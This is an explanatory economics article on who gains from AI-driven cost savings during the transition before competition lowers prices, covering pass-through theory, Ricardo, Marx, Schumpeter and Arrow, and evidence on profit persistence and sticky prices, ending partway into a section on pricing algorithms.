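# Who captures the early surplus from AI automation before competition lowers prices

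## What is the surplus from automation, and who can receive it?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. A firm that automates successfully can make the same product at lower cost, and it may keep selling at the old price for a while. Economists have argued for two centuries about who gets the savings. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because firms can now automate writing, programming, customer service and other office work that earlier machines did not do.

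Take a firm that prepares tax returns for $100 each. A return costs the firm $80, mostly in staff time. The firm brings in an AI system and the cost falls to $60. That $20 is the surplus from automation: the value that appears when the same work costs less, before anyone has laid claim to it. (The firm was already making $20 on each return. That older profit is a separate matter.)

Five parties can receive the new $20. The firm's owners keep all of it if the price stays at $100 and nobody else gets a share. AI suppliers, meaning the firms that sell chips, computing power or models, take some of it if they charge more than their costs. Workers may get higher pay, customers may get a lower price, and the state taxes the profit that remains. The money is more likely to be split among several of these parties than to go entirely to one. The split below uses invented numbers.

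| Recipient | How the money arrives | Part of the $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The price falls from $100 to $95 | $5 |
| AI suppliers | The AI bill exceeds the suppliers' own costs | $6 |
| Workers | The remaining staff get a raise | $1 |
| The state | A 25% tax on the $8 of extra profit still left | $2 |
| The firm's owners | What remains after tax | $6 |

This sum works only if the $60 counts the AI at what it costs the suppliers to provide. The firm's own accounts would show a cost of $67, because the firm also pays the suppliers' $6 and the workers' $1. Anyone who estimated the surplus from those accounts alone would find $13 and miss the rest.

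Workers can both gain and lose from automation. Most of the $20 was wages, so if the firm now needs fewer hours of staff time, the people who worked those hours lose that income. The economy as a whole gains only to the extent that they find other useful work.

### Cost, margin, markup and pass-through

The $80 and the $60 are marginal costs, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. A fixed cost does not change with the number of units sold. Suppose the firm spends $1 million adapting the AI system to its work and then prepares 100,000 returns a year. It saves $2 million a year, but half of the first year's saving goes to paying for the system. In economics, rent is income above what was needed to get the work or capital supplied, so the firm earns rent only on what it collects after recovering the $1 million and an ordinary return for the risk. A large profit on each unit may be rent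 or the slow recovery of a large outlay, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single year's figures.

Margin is profit as a share of revenue, so it depends on the measure of profit. Gross profit deducts only the direct cost of what the firm sold. Operating profit also deducts overheads such as administration and development. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) does not deduct the yearly charge for ageing equipment and software. If the tax firm holds its price at $100, its gross margin rises from 20% to 40%, and its markup (price divided by marginal cost) rises from 1.25 to about 1.67.

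Pass-through is the change in price divided by the change in marginal cost. If marginal cost falls by $20 and the price falls from $100 to $90, pass-through is 0.5, meaning the price falls by 50 cents for each dollar saved. Pass-through depends on competition and on how buyers respond to price.

Any of these measures can mislead on its own. Suppose the firm cuts its price to $80. Pass-through is 1, customers receive the whole $20, and the owners earn $20 on each return, as before. Yet the gross margin rises from 20% to 25%, because the same $20 is now a share of smaller revenue. To keep the margin at 20%, the firm would have to charge $75, a $25 cut, which is more than the $20 it saved. So a rising margin after automation is, by itself, weak evidence that a firm kept the savings.

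Customers can gain even if prices don't change. If the tax firm still charges $100 but returns the finished form in an hour instead of a week, its clients are better off, but a price index won't show the gain unless statisticians adjust it for quality. A free feature, such as a chat assistant that answers questions about the return, has no price to record. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists similar gains, including faster customer service, more accurate search results and better medical diagnosis, and concludes that the benefit from AI may exceed what conventional measures show. The index will also miss the loss to customers when a firm replaces a competent human adviser with a poor automated one at the same price, which is in effect a price increase.

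### The first adopter and the followers

People discussing automation tend to conflate who gains during the transition period with who gains after it. The transition period runs from the first firm's cost saving until imitation and entry have brought prices down. The claim that consumers will benefit may be right about the years after the transition but wrong about the transition itself.

An example in CORE Econ's *Technology and incentives* shows how one phase turns into the other. All the firms in a cloth trade use a method that costs £50 per 100 metres. Coal has become cheap, and one firm finds that it can make the same cloth for £40 by using more coal and fewer workers. The market price stays the same, so the firm earns an extra £10 in profit, which the textbook calls an innovation rent. Other firms then copy the method and produce more cloth, which lowers the price until nobody earns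 the extra £10. By then, firms that kept the old method cannot cover their costs and go bankrupt. Owners whose firms switch early therefore gain for a time, but those who switch too late may lose everything.

### Ricardo, Marx and Schumpeter on temporary profit

Ricardo described this idea in 1821, in the chapter "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Whoever discovers a machine, or first puts it to good use, makes "great profits for a time". As the machine comes into general use, competition lowers the price to the cost of production. The capitalist then earns the same money profits as before and gains only as a consumer, because the money buys more.

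Ricardo had once thought that labourers would share in the cheaper goods in the same way, and the chapter is famous because he took this back. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, and £2,000 of that is profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, and the year ends with a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. He still takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages, less than half the previous £13,000.

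The argument relies on the classical idea that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods saved beforehand, which most later economists abandoned. Ricardo also qualified it himself. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually, that cheaper goods make it easier to save and so to hire again, and that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. But he still concluded that the labourers' suspicion of machines was "not founded on prejudice and error". In his example, workers lose even though the capitalist earns no more than before, so their loss does not depend on the first user's temporary profit.

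In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx gives a numerical example of the first adopter's gain. Twelve hours' work produces 12 articles, which sell for a shilling (12 pence) each. Materials and wear on equipment cost 6 pence per article, and the day's wage is 5 shillings. One capitalist then doubles output to 24 articles a day. To sell twice as many articles, he undercuts his rivals and charges 10 pence. The last column below is calculated from Marx's figures, assuming the wage stays the same.

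| | Before | One firm has the new method | All firms have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per working day | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Price of an article | 12 pence | 10 pence | 9 pence |
| Cost of an article (materials and wages) | 11 pence | 8.5 pence | 8.5 pence |
| Owner's gain per working day | 1 shilling | 3 shillings | 1 shilling |

High pass-through and high early profits can go together. In the middle column, cost falls by 2.5 pence per article and price by 2, which in modern terms is a pass-through of 0.8. Customers receive most of the saving on each article even while the innovator is alone in the market. His daily gain still triples, because he sells twice as many articles and keeps the remaining half-penny of the saving on each.

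Marx, like Ricardo, thought the extra gain ends when the method spreads, but he put more emphasis on competition forcing rivals to adopt it. In a later chapter, he called the early phase a "transition period", in which machinery is "a sort of monopoly" and profits are exceptional. He added that better or cheaper machines may soon make the present one obsolete, so the owner runs it for as many hours a day as he can, which lengthens his workers' day.

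Marx departs from Ricardo on what happens once all producers use the new method. If the cheaper good is something workers must buy, such as shirts, it costs less to keep a worker alive, and wages can fall. In his example, the day's wage drops from five shillings to three, and the capitalist's share of the day's product rises from one shilling to three. Every capitalist gains, and the gain lasts. This argument assumes that wages fall with the price of necessities, but real wages in the industrial countries later rose far above subsistence, so cheaper goods eventually benefited the people who bought them.

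The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter put temporary profit at the center of his theory of capitalism. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he gives the example of someone who brings power looms into a trade that weaves by hand, so that one worker makes as much cloth as six did before. The newcomer earns a surplus only if three conditions hold. The extra cloth must not lower the price so much that the larger output earns no more than the smaller one did. The loom must cost less per day than the wages of the five workers it replaces, after allowing for any fall in the price. And something must be left after the newcomer's own demand has raised wages and other input prices. The surplus then lasts until imitators enter the trade and erode it over "a longer or shorter period of progressive diminution".

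Schumpeter was more exact than his predecessors about who receives the profit. It goes to whoever introduces the looms into the economy, whether by making them, using them or both, and not to someone who only invents them. A workshop that builds looms to order just recovers its costs, and a weaver who buys looms and follows the instructions pays so much for them at first that hardly any profit remains. By the same reasoning, an AI-using firm that buys a standard product and runs it as directed should not expect to keep much of its $20, at least early on.

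Schumpeter also wrote that in very many cases a smaller profit would have produced the same effort, although the hope of an outsized prize attracts people who never win one. The excess profit is rent by the definition given earlier. He connected this to taxation himself, but cautioned that a tax on profit may also reduce the saving that pays for new equipment.

Schumpeter described two ways a gain from innovation can outlast imitation. Part of it may go to the owners of a scarce resource. When a planter switches from sugar cane to cotton, competition eventually lowers the receipts, and any surplus that remains becomes higher rent on the land. Or the innovator may have a permanent monopoly, such as a trust with no outside competitors, and keep the surplus as monopoly revenue. Otherwise, the gain passes into lower prices and higher pay for labor and land. Schumpeter thus expected a much better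 outcome for workers than Ricardo or Marx did, but he assumed that employers would keep competing for workers after the new method had spread.

Ricardo, Marx and Schumpeter all expected the first adopter to receive the early gain and competition to take it away. They disagreed about who would benefit afterwards. Ricardo expected cheaper goods for everyone who still had an income, but feared that some labourers might not have one. Marx expected a lasting gain for capitalists as a class, and Schumpeter expected one for customers, workers and landowners.

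Schumpeter considered the American economist John Bates Clark's account of profit the nearest to his own. *Economic essays*, a volume in Clark's honor, explains that Clark isolated "pure profit" by imagining a society without change and asking what would disappear. Later theory has mostly built on Schumpeter. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, turned creative destruction into a formal model of growth. In their model, each innovator takes over the previous one's business, so a firm can lose its profit to a better product as well as to a copy.

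That possibility makes the two phases harder to separate. If a new saving arrives every year, some firm is always in its transition period, and total profits can stay high even though no single firm's advantage lasts. Schumpeter compared the upper strata of society to hotels that are always full, but of "people who are forever changing." Whether the firms earning these profits do change, and how fast, is an empirical question.

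Most firms do not yet use AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The paper concludes, with moderate confidence, that the rents from AI remain concentrated and that a broad gain in labor income has not yet clearly outweighed them. At that level of adoption, the profits and prices recorded so far come from the transition period, before most rivals have had the chance to copy the early adopters.

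## How much of a cost saving does a firm pass on in its prices?

A firm whose cost falls by $20 may leave its price unchanged, cut it by a few dollars or, in some markets, cut it by more than $20. The size of the cut depends mostly on how many competitors have the same saving and on how buyers respond when the price falls. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying taxes, because a tax of $1 per unit affects a seller like a $1 rise in marginal cost. The same formulas apply when costs fall.

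### Perfect competition and monopoly

Under perfect competition, each firm is too small to move the market price. If a single firm finds a cheaper method, like the first cloth maker in CORE Econ's example, the price stays the same and the firm keeps the whole saving, so its pass-through is zero.

Suppose instead that every firm's cost falls by $1, and call pass-through ρ. The price falls by ρ dollars, and sellers are better off by the remaining 1 − ρ on each unit. Buyers respond to their part by buying more, in proportion to the elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%). Sellers respond to theirs by producing more, in proportion to the elasticity of supply. The market clears when the two increases are equal:

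ρ × elasticity of demand = (1 − ρ) × elasticity of supply

ρ = elasticity of supply / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

If both elasticities are 1, customers get half of the saving. If firms can expand without raising their marginal cost, supply is perfectly elastic and customers get all of it. So even a perfectly competitive industry may keep part of a saving if expanding raises marginal cost, for instance because every tax firm needs more of the same scarce reviewers. The reviewers may then collect some of the saving, like the landowners in Schumpeter's cotton example.

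Even without competitors, a monopolist lowers its price when its cost falls, because each extra sale now earns more. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, so that each $1 off the price brings one more sale. A monopolist with marginal cost c earns (P − c) × (100 − P), which is largest when P is halfway between c and 100. It charges $70 when its cost is $40, and $60 when its cost is $20. The $20 fall in cost lowers the price by $10, so pass-through is one half, as it is for any straight-line demand curve.

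### Cournot competition

Most markets lie between these two cases. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, a few firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until everything sells. The model suits firms that must commit to capacity before they sell.

Take the same demand curve. One more unit brings a firm its margin, P − c, but also lowers the price by $1 on each of the q units it already sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which is where q = P − c. Adding this up over n firms makes total output equal to nP minus the sum of their marginal costs. Total output is also 100 − P, so

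P = (100 + sum of the firms' marginal costs) / (n + 1)

The firms' costs affect the price only through their sum. If each of the n firms saves $1 per unit, the sum falls by n dollars and the price falls by n/(n+1) dollars. If only one firm saves $1, the price falls by 1/(n+1) dollars. With two firms, the price falls by about 67 cents when both save and 33 cents when one does. With nine firms, it falls by 90 cents when all save and 10 cents when one does.

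More competition therefore leads firms to pass on more of a saving that they all have, but less of a saving that only one of them has. During the transition, pass-through starts at the single-firm rate and moves towards the industry-wide rate as rivals adopt the method.

The first half of that result assumes that marginal cost does not change with output. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2023) shows that if marginal cost rises even modestly with output, stronger competition can reduce pass-through. On the second half, *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by the consultancy RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found several studies in which firms passed on shared cost changes more fully than changes that affected them alone. It found none that directly tested how competition affects the pass-through of a single firm's saving, so the case for the start of the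 transition period rests mostly on theory.

### A worked example with four firms

Suppose four firms face the demand curve P = 100 − Q. Each has a marginal cost of 40 and a fixed cost of 144. The price is (100 + 160)/5 = 52, and each firm sells 12 units at a margin of 12. Its total margin of 144 just covers the fixed cost. Then a new method lowers marginal cost to 20.

| | Before | One firm adopts | All four adopt | A fifth firm enters |
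|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 52 | 48 | 36 | 33.3 |
| Total output | 48 | 52 | 64 | 66.7 |
| Net profit of each adopter | – | 640 | 112 | 34 |
| Net profit of each other firm | 0 | −80 | – | – |
| Customers' gain since the start | – | 200 | 896 | 1,070 |
| All firms' gain since the start | – | 400 | 448 | 169 |
| Customers' share of the total gain | – | 33% | 67% | 86% |

The customers' gain is the increase in the gap between the most they would have paid and what they paid. With this demand curve, the gap is half the square of total output, so it rises from 1,152 to 1,352 when the first firm adopts.

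That firm now sells 28 units at a margin of 28, which leaves 640 after its fixed cost. Its three rivals each sell 8 units at a margin of 8 and lose 80. Customers gain 200, the adopter gains 640 and the rivals lose 240, for a total gain of 600. The adopter therefore gains more than the whole economy, and the difference comes from its rivals' revenue. Pass-through is only 0.2, because the price falls by 4 when one firm's cost falls by 20.

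Once all four firms have adopted, the price falls to 36 and pass-through reaches 0.8. Each firm earns 112, less than a fifth of what the pioneer was making but more than any of them made before. That profit attracts a fifth firm. A sixth would lose about 13, so entry stops there, with every firm still earning 34. (The fifth firm's arrival actually reduces the total gain, from 1,344 to 1,239, because the industry now pays a fifth fixed cost. Customers are better off by 174 and the firms worse off by 279.)

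The second column could also lead to a different outcome if the three rivals can't copy the method and can avoid their fixed cost by closing. Two of them will then leave. With one firm at a cost of 20 and one at 40, the price is 53.3, slightly higher than before anyone had the new method, so customers are worse off. The adopter earns 967. The forecast that customers eventually benefit therefore depends on rivals being able to copy the method quickly enough to avoid closing.

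The table leaves out workers' losses. If marginal cost consisted entirely of wages, the industry's wage bill would fall by 640, from 1,920 to 1,280, once all four firms had adopted, despite the higher output. That loss is nearly half of the 1,344 that customers and owners gain, though workers who find other jobs will recover some of it.

### From pass-through to the split of the gains

In the third column, pass-through is 0.8 but customers receive two thirds of the gain, not 80%. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, worked out the general relation between the two numbers by extending the old principles of tax incidence to markets with imperfect competition. For similar firms that all have the same small saving, Weyl and Fabinger derive

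customers' gain / firms' gain = ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

Here θ measures the firms' market power. It is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly and 1/n in a Cournot model with n firms. With four firms, θ is 1/4, and if ρ is 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.4, or two to one.

This is because firms gain in two ways. For each $1 saved per unit, customers get 80 cents. The firms keep the other 20 cents and earn another 20 cents from the extra sales that the lower price brings in. Customers therefore get two thirds of the total gain of $1.20. A monopolist facing a straight demand curve gains the full dollar, and its customers gain another 50 cents, which is a third of the total.

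Someone who knows the pass-through rate and roughly how competitive the industry is can therefore estimate the split without knowing the whole demand curve. But the formula doesn't cover the case where only one firm has the saving, so the 33% in the second column needed a separate calculation.

### Why pass-through can exceed one

The demand curve so far has been a straight line, which means each further dollar off the price adds the same number of sales. If the curve is convex, each further dollar off adds more sales than the last, so a firm that has started cutting its price has reason to continue. If the curve is convex enough, the price falls by more than the cost does.

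In an example from RBB Economics, adapted here to a falling cost, a monopolist faces a constant elasticity of demand of 2, so a 1% price cut always raises sales by about 2%. Its most profitable price is then twice its marginal cost. When the cost falls from 4 to 3, the price falls from 8 to 6, so pass-through is 2. (Price and cost both fall by 25%, so a study that compared percentages would report pass-through of 1. Published estimates use both measures, which makes them hard to compare.) By Weyl and Fabinger's formula, the monopolist's customers receive two thirds of the gain, the same share as with four Cournot firms and straight-line demand.

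Firms can lose from a cost saving that their whole industry shares. RBB Economics notes that when demand is very convex, a rise in costs across an industry can increase profits. By the same reasoning, a fall in costs can reduce profits, because competition lowers the price by more than the firms save.

Economists have rarely estimated the curvature of demand, but Weyl and Fabinger suggest a way to guess at it. If what people will pay for a product is proportional to their income, demand has the same shape as the income distribution. Among high earners in most countries, that shape implies a monopoly pass-through of between 1.5 and 3. If a product instead saves every buyer about the same amount of money, buyers value it about equally, so a price cut attracts few new customers and pass-through is likely to be below one. This is probably true of much business software that automates a routine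 task.

Measured pass-through rates vary as widely as the theory allows. The studies that RBB Economics reviewed put the pass-through of shared cost changes anywhere from 20% to well over 100%. The rate for coffee is close to 100%. *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by the economist Kunal Sangani, reports that when bean prices rise, sellers add the same number of cents to cheap and expensive varieties. But a rise in bean prices reaches every seller at once, unlike an early AI saving. Many studies also find that prices rise faster after cost increases than they fall after cost decreases. The gap eventually closes, after a delay that follows no consistent pattern, and sellers keep the difference until then. Evidence on falling costs, such as that from Indian manufacturers after tariff cuts, is therefore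 a better guide to automation than evidence on rising costs.

*Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves, in a simple and general model, that expected pass-through is the same when shops only use prices ending in 9. A shop that can only charge $19.99 or $18.99 will ignore many small savings, until one more leads it to cut the price by a whole dollar. The argument that such shops seem likely to keep small savings has nonetheless helped to defeat major antitrust cases.

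### Savings in fixed cost

AI often lowers the cost of developing a product rather than the cost of supplying one more unit. Software is the clearest case, since a program may take years of work to write and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Development is a fixed cost, so a saving on it needn't affect the price in the short run. Fixed costs don't appear in the Cournot firm's rule, q = P − c, or affect the monopolist's choice of a price halfway between c and 100.

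Suppose the four firms are as they were before the new method, but AI cuts their fixed cost from 144 to 90 and leaves marginal cost at 40. The price stays at 52 at first, so each firm earns 54 instead of nothing and customers get none of the saving. A fifth firm would earn 100 before fixed cost, which is enough to cover a fixed cost of 90 but was not enough to cover 144. When that firm enters, the price falls to 50 and each firm's profit falls to 10. If the fixed cost had dropped only to 105, no firm would have entered, and the four firms could have kept the saving indefinitely.

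RBB Economics describes several exceptions. A firm bidding for a long contract counts all the costs of fulfilling it, including equipment and development, so a saving on either can lower the bid immediately. Some businesses set prices to recover all their costs plus a target return. A large customer may also be able to make the product itself. If the fixed cost of doing so falls, its threat to leave becomes more credible, and it can negotiate a lower price without any new seller entering the market. This could matter a good deal in business software, where the same tools that help a vendor write code also help its customers.

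AI can also lower a firm's fixed costs while raising its marginal cost. A software company that adds an AI assistant may spend less on programming but pay for computing each time a customer asks a question. Its total costs may fall even though its marginal cost rises, and the change in marginal cost affects the price first.

### Arrow's drastic and non-drastic innovations

In the four-firm example, the adopter uses the new method itself. If an inventor instead licenses the method to a whole industry, customers may get none of the saving, even if the industry is perfectly competitive. Arrow (1962) showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that whether customers benefit depends on the size of the saving.

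Suppose many competing firms make a product at a cost of 40, sell it at 40 and face the usual demand curve. An inventor can lower the cost to 20 and charges a royalty on each unit. The inventor would earn the most if the product sold at 60, the price a monopolist with a cost of 20 would set. But any firm can go back to the old method and sell at 40, so the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 20. Including the royalty, the firms' costs are still 40, so the price stays at 40 and the inventor collects 20 on each of 60 units, or 1,200. Economists call such an innovation non-drastic.

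An innovation is drastic if the inventor's preferred price is below the old cost. If the old cost is 80 instead, the inventor still prefers a price of 60, and nobody using the old method can profitably match it. The price falls from 80 to 60, the inventor earns 1,600, and customers gain 600.

A drastic innovation requires a very large saving. When the old cost is 40, even a method that cut the cost to zero would be non-drastic with this demand curve, since a monopolist would then charge 50. An AI supplier with no close competitor is in the position of Arrow's inventor. If its system cuts a customer's costs by 10% or 20%, the supplier could in principle take the whole saving, leaving the firms that use the AI with nothing to pass on.

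Arrow reached this result by setting aside the difficulty of collecting royalties, which he didn't think was small. He wrote that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, that staff who change jobs spread it, and that legal protection is only a partial barrier. The result also assumes a single inventor. Two suppliers with equally good systems would undercut each other's royalties, and the price of the product would fall towards 20.

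He drew the distinction to compare incentives to invent. In the non-drastic example, the licensing inventor gains 1,200. A monopoly that made the same discovery would gain only 700, because it was already earning 900 with the old method and its profit would rise to 1,600. Firms sheltered from competition therefore have less reason to look for savings, regardless of how much they pass on.

### Customers who do not compare prices

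In all of these models, a product has one price. In practice, sellers often charge different prices for the same thing, and some customers are captive, meaning they consider only one seller. *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion* (Albrecht and Whitmeyer, 2026) studies pass-through in such markets. A firm with many captive customers has higher margins and passes on less of a saving, unless demand is very convex.

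Their formula simplifies when sellers are identical and each customer buys one unit, up to some maximum price, and sees either every price or only one. Average pass-through then equals the share of customers who compare prices. Suppose clients will pay up to $100 for a tax return, 60% of them compare prices, and the cost per return falls from $80 to $60. A firm can always charge $100 and sell only to clients who see no other price. Competition for the other clients reduces its profit to what it would earn that way, but no further. The average price paid is therefore 60% of the cost plus 40% of $100. It falls from $88 to $76, so customers receive $12 of the $20 saving.

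With two firms, the average price falls by about $12.80 for clients who compare prices but only about $10.80 for those who don't. Garrod, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Cost Pass-Through when Prices are Dispersed*, find the same pattern for a wide range of demand curves, those on which a monopolist would pass on less than the full cost saving. On more convex curves, customers who don't compare get the larger price cut. Garrod and colleagues point out that where customers who compare gain more, regulators who worry about vulnerable customers should watch falling costs more closely than rising ones. Earlier research they cite suggests that people who don't shop around tend to be older, poorer and less educated.

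The evidence is mixed on whether customers who search more receive more of a cost change. In German and French fuel markets, drivers who seek out the cheapest stations sometimes receive more of it than other drivers and sometimes less. Albrecht and Whitmeyer also cite a study of price-comparison websites in which sellers passed on less of a cost increase when customers searched more. Both papers can explain such differences by the curvature of demand, but this explanation is difficult to check because hardly anyone has measured that curvature.

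Adding sellers does not reliably have the same effect as getting more customers to compare prices. In Garrod and colleagues' model, pass-through moves closer to one when a larger share of customers compare. Adding firms can move it further from one for captive customers, who buy from the same firm regardless, because each firm is then less likely to win the customers who compare and has more reason to focus on its captive ones.

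## What ends the early profit, and what prolongs it?

In the four-firm example, the pioneer earns 640 while it alone has the new method. If that is a yearly figure, a five-year lead earns it 3,200. How long the profit lasts can matter as much as the size of the saving, and it depends on how fast rivals copy the method, newcomers enter and customers react.

### Imitation when rivals can rent the same model

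To copy a cost saving, rivals have to learn that it exists, get the technology and reorganize their work around it. Getting the technology is much faster with AI than with most earlier machines, because a rival can rent the same model, often on the same day. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that the number of models on sale and the number of companies that run them for customers have both grown sharply. Open-source models now cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A firm that merely uses AI can rarely keep the model from its competitors. If a whole trade adopts AI at about the same time, no firm has a period when it alone benefits from the saving.

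Reorganizing the work takes longer. The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today* points out that AI raises productivity only when firms also invest in skills, data and business processes, and that much of this investment is hard to imitate. The investment also favors large firms. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, developing an AI system costs so much upfront that a firm must use the system on a large scale to break even. The tax firm from the first section recovers the $1 million it spent in six months because it prepares 100,000 returns a year. A rival that prepares 5,000 would need ten years.

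A small rival will probably wait until a software vendor sells a finished product and spreads the development cost over many buyers. Demirer and colleagues describe such applications as still in their infancy outside a few industries, although startups with billions of dollars in venture capital are building them. A large early adopter may therefore keep its lead until those products arrive, when vendors may take part of the saving from automation.

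### New firms and customers who leave

A newcomer cares about what it would earn after entering, which is less than the existing firms earn now. The fifth firm in the example earns only 34. If it first had to spend 200 on licences and on building a reputation, it would need almost six years to earn that back, and it might stay out. AI reduces some costs of entry, such as programming and routine office work, but it can't supply a licence or a record of satisfied clients. It may also help existing firms match a newcomer's low price within the hour, which would leave the newcomer little time to win customers.

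Customers can also end the early profit by doing the work themselves or threatening to. To negotiate a lower price, they need some idea of what the seller saves. They can't see this directly, but a client that uses AI for similar work can make a good guess. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) to search, negotiate and buy at much lower cost than people do. This would help small customers most, since large ones already employ people to negotiate.

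### How long have above-normal profits lasted?

Economists have measured how quickly unusually high profits return to normal, though not for AI. *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (Fama and French, 2000) estimates that the gap between a company's profitability and its normal level closes by about 38% a year. At that rate, a company whose profitability is 10 percentage points above normal would be 6.2 points above after one year, 3.8 after two and 0.9 after five. Large gaps close faster than small ones, which suggests that competitors respond more quickly when profits are very high. But profits above the normal level fall more slowly than profits below it recover.

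Later research is broadly consistent with profits lasting for years. *Successful in the Long Run* (Hirsch, 2018) combined 36 papers and found moderate persistence, along with signs that journals favor findings of persistence. *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) compared four overlapping periods between 1950 and 1999. Competition increased after the US economy opened to foreign rivals, but profits seem to have eroded more slowly again in the last period.

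These estimates can overstate or understate how quickly rivals copy a single saving. A company's profit may fall the next year because a lucky contract ended, even if no rival copied anything, so 38% probably overstates the speed of imitation. Profit may also stay high because the company finds a new saving each year, even though rivals copy each one quickly.

### Patents, secrecy and complementary assets

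A patent can exclude imitators for up to 20 years, but a firm that rents an AI model doesn't hold the patents on it. Secrecy is more useful to such a firm, because competitors can buy a product and take it apart but can't see how another firm's staff prepare tax returns. AI weakens this protection when the saving comes from a standard product, because the supplier has an incentive to tell the firm's rivals what the product can do. Secrecy still protects what the firm has built itself, such as its data and procedures.

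*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, is the classic account of who profits when imitation is easy. To earn revenue from an invention, an innovator needs complementary assets such as factories, sales networks, service staff or a reputation. If rivals can copy the invention but not these assets, the profit goes to whoever owns the assets. One of Teece's examples is the British company EMI, which pioneered the CT scanner but left the business within about eight years. General Electric, which already had a sales and service organization for medical equipment, became the leader.

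Widely available models make Teece's argument more relevant. When every tax firm can rent the same system, the largest gains are likely to go to the firm with the most clients, the best records of their past returns or a name clients trust. The firm may have had these advantages before AI, in which case AI makes them more valuable even though the firm invented nothing. But AI can also make some complementary assets less scarce. If a firm's advantage was its large staff of trained preparers, a model that does most of their work reduces that advantage.

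### Switching costs and long contracts

Switching costs are the money, time and risk involved in changing suppliers. If changing tax preparers costs a client $15 in time and trouble, a rival has to charge at least $15 less to win the client. A firm whose cost has fallen to $60 can therefore charge up to about $75, even if a rival with the same cost is willing to sell at $60. Firms may give part of this gain back to customers through introductory discounts, because attracting a client lets them charge the higher price later.

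AI could raise or lower switching costs. It can transfer records and rewrite the connections between two software systems, which makes leaving easier. But a system that has learned a client's files and habits is harder to replace. Evidence from the market for AI models is mixed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their study, found frequent turnover among the leading models, so customers evidently can move. Yet most firms concentrate their use on one model, which may reflect switching costs or a preference for whichever model is best at the moment.

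Long contracts delay price cuts. If a firm's three-year contracts expire evenly over time, they have an average of 18 months left when its costs fall. Even if every client gets the full $20 cut at renewal, a firm with 100,000 returns a year keeps about $3 million in the meantime. A buyer who expects AI to keep lowering the cost of the work should ask for a shorter contract or a clause that reopens the price.

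### Why prices are slow to fall

In *Prices Rise Faster Than They Fall* (2000), Sam Peltzman studied 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods. In more than two thirds of these markets, prices responded faster when costs rose than when they fell. On average, the immediate response to a cost increase was at least twice as large as the response to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months. Peltzman found no correlation between this asymmetry and measures of weak competition, even though weak competition seems an obvious explanation.

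A Finnish tax cut shows that the delay can be much longer. *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* (Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues, 2020) studied hairdressers, whose value-added tax the government cut from 22% to 8% in January 2007 and restored in January 2012. It compared them with beauty salons, which are a separate trade in Finland and didn't get the cut. Passing on the full cut would have lowered hairdressers' prices by about 11.5%. Hairdressers kept most of it as profit, and their prices responded twice as strongly when the tax went back up. Five years after the cut, prices were therefore higher than if the tax had never changed. The paper also found a similar asymmetry across all value-added tax changes in the European Union from 1996 to 2015.

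This casts doubt on the view that competition soon passes on any saving that a whole trade shares. Every hairdresser got the cut at the same time, so none had to copy a rival, and customers could read about it in the newspaper. Hairdressers may have been unable to serve many more clients. Under ordinary supply and demand, that would limit how far prices fell, but it should also have limited how far they later rose. Fixed price lists and inflation can explain a delay of months, but not of years. Benzarti and colleagues suggest that customers' ideas of fairness play a part. In earlier surveys, people accepted price rises that followed higher costs and didn't resent a firm that kept a saving. If fairness does explain the delay, sellers have little to fear from keeping an AI saving, at least until customers change their minds about what is fair.

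Sellers may find small savings especially easy to keep. Chen and colleagues (2008) examined about 100 million weekly prices for 18,037 products at a US supermarket chain and found that small price increases were more common than small decreases. This is likely because shoppers don't notice a change of a few cents, so a store can raise a price slightly without losing customers but wouldn't gain any by cutting it slightly. For the same reason, sellers could keep AI savings that arrive a little at a time.

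Automated pricing should at least make prices less sticky, since software can change them every hour, but firms will still lower them only when doing so raises profit. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) compared how industries' prices reacted to unexpected interest-rate changes from 2010 to 2019. After a one-point rise in rates, prices fell by an extra 0.17% over two years in industries whose share of AI pricing jobs was one standard deviation above average. The effect is small, and prices fell because demand weakened, not because costs dropped.

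### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Pricing software could prolong the early profit even after every rival has the same costs. Normally a firm with lower costs cuts its price to take customers from its rivals, as Marx's capitalist did. If the rivals' software immediately matches every cut, the firm wins few customers and has less reason to cut.

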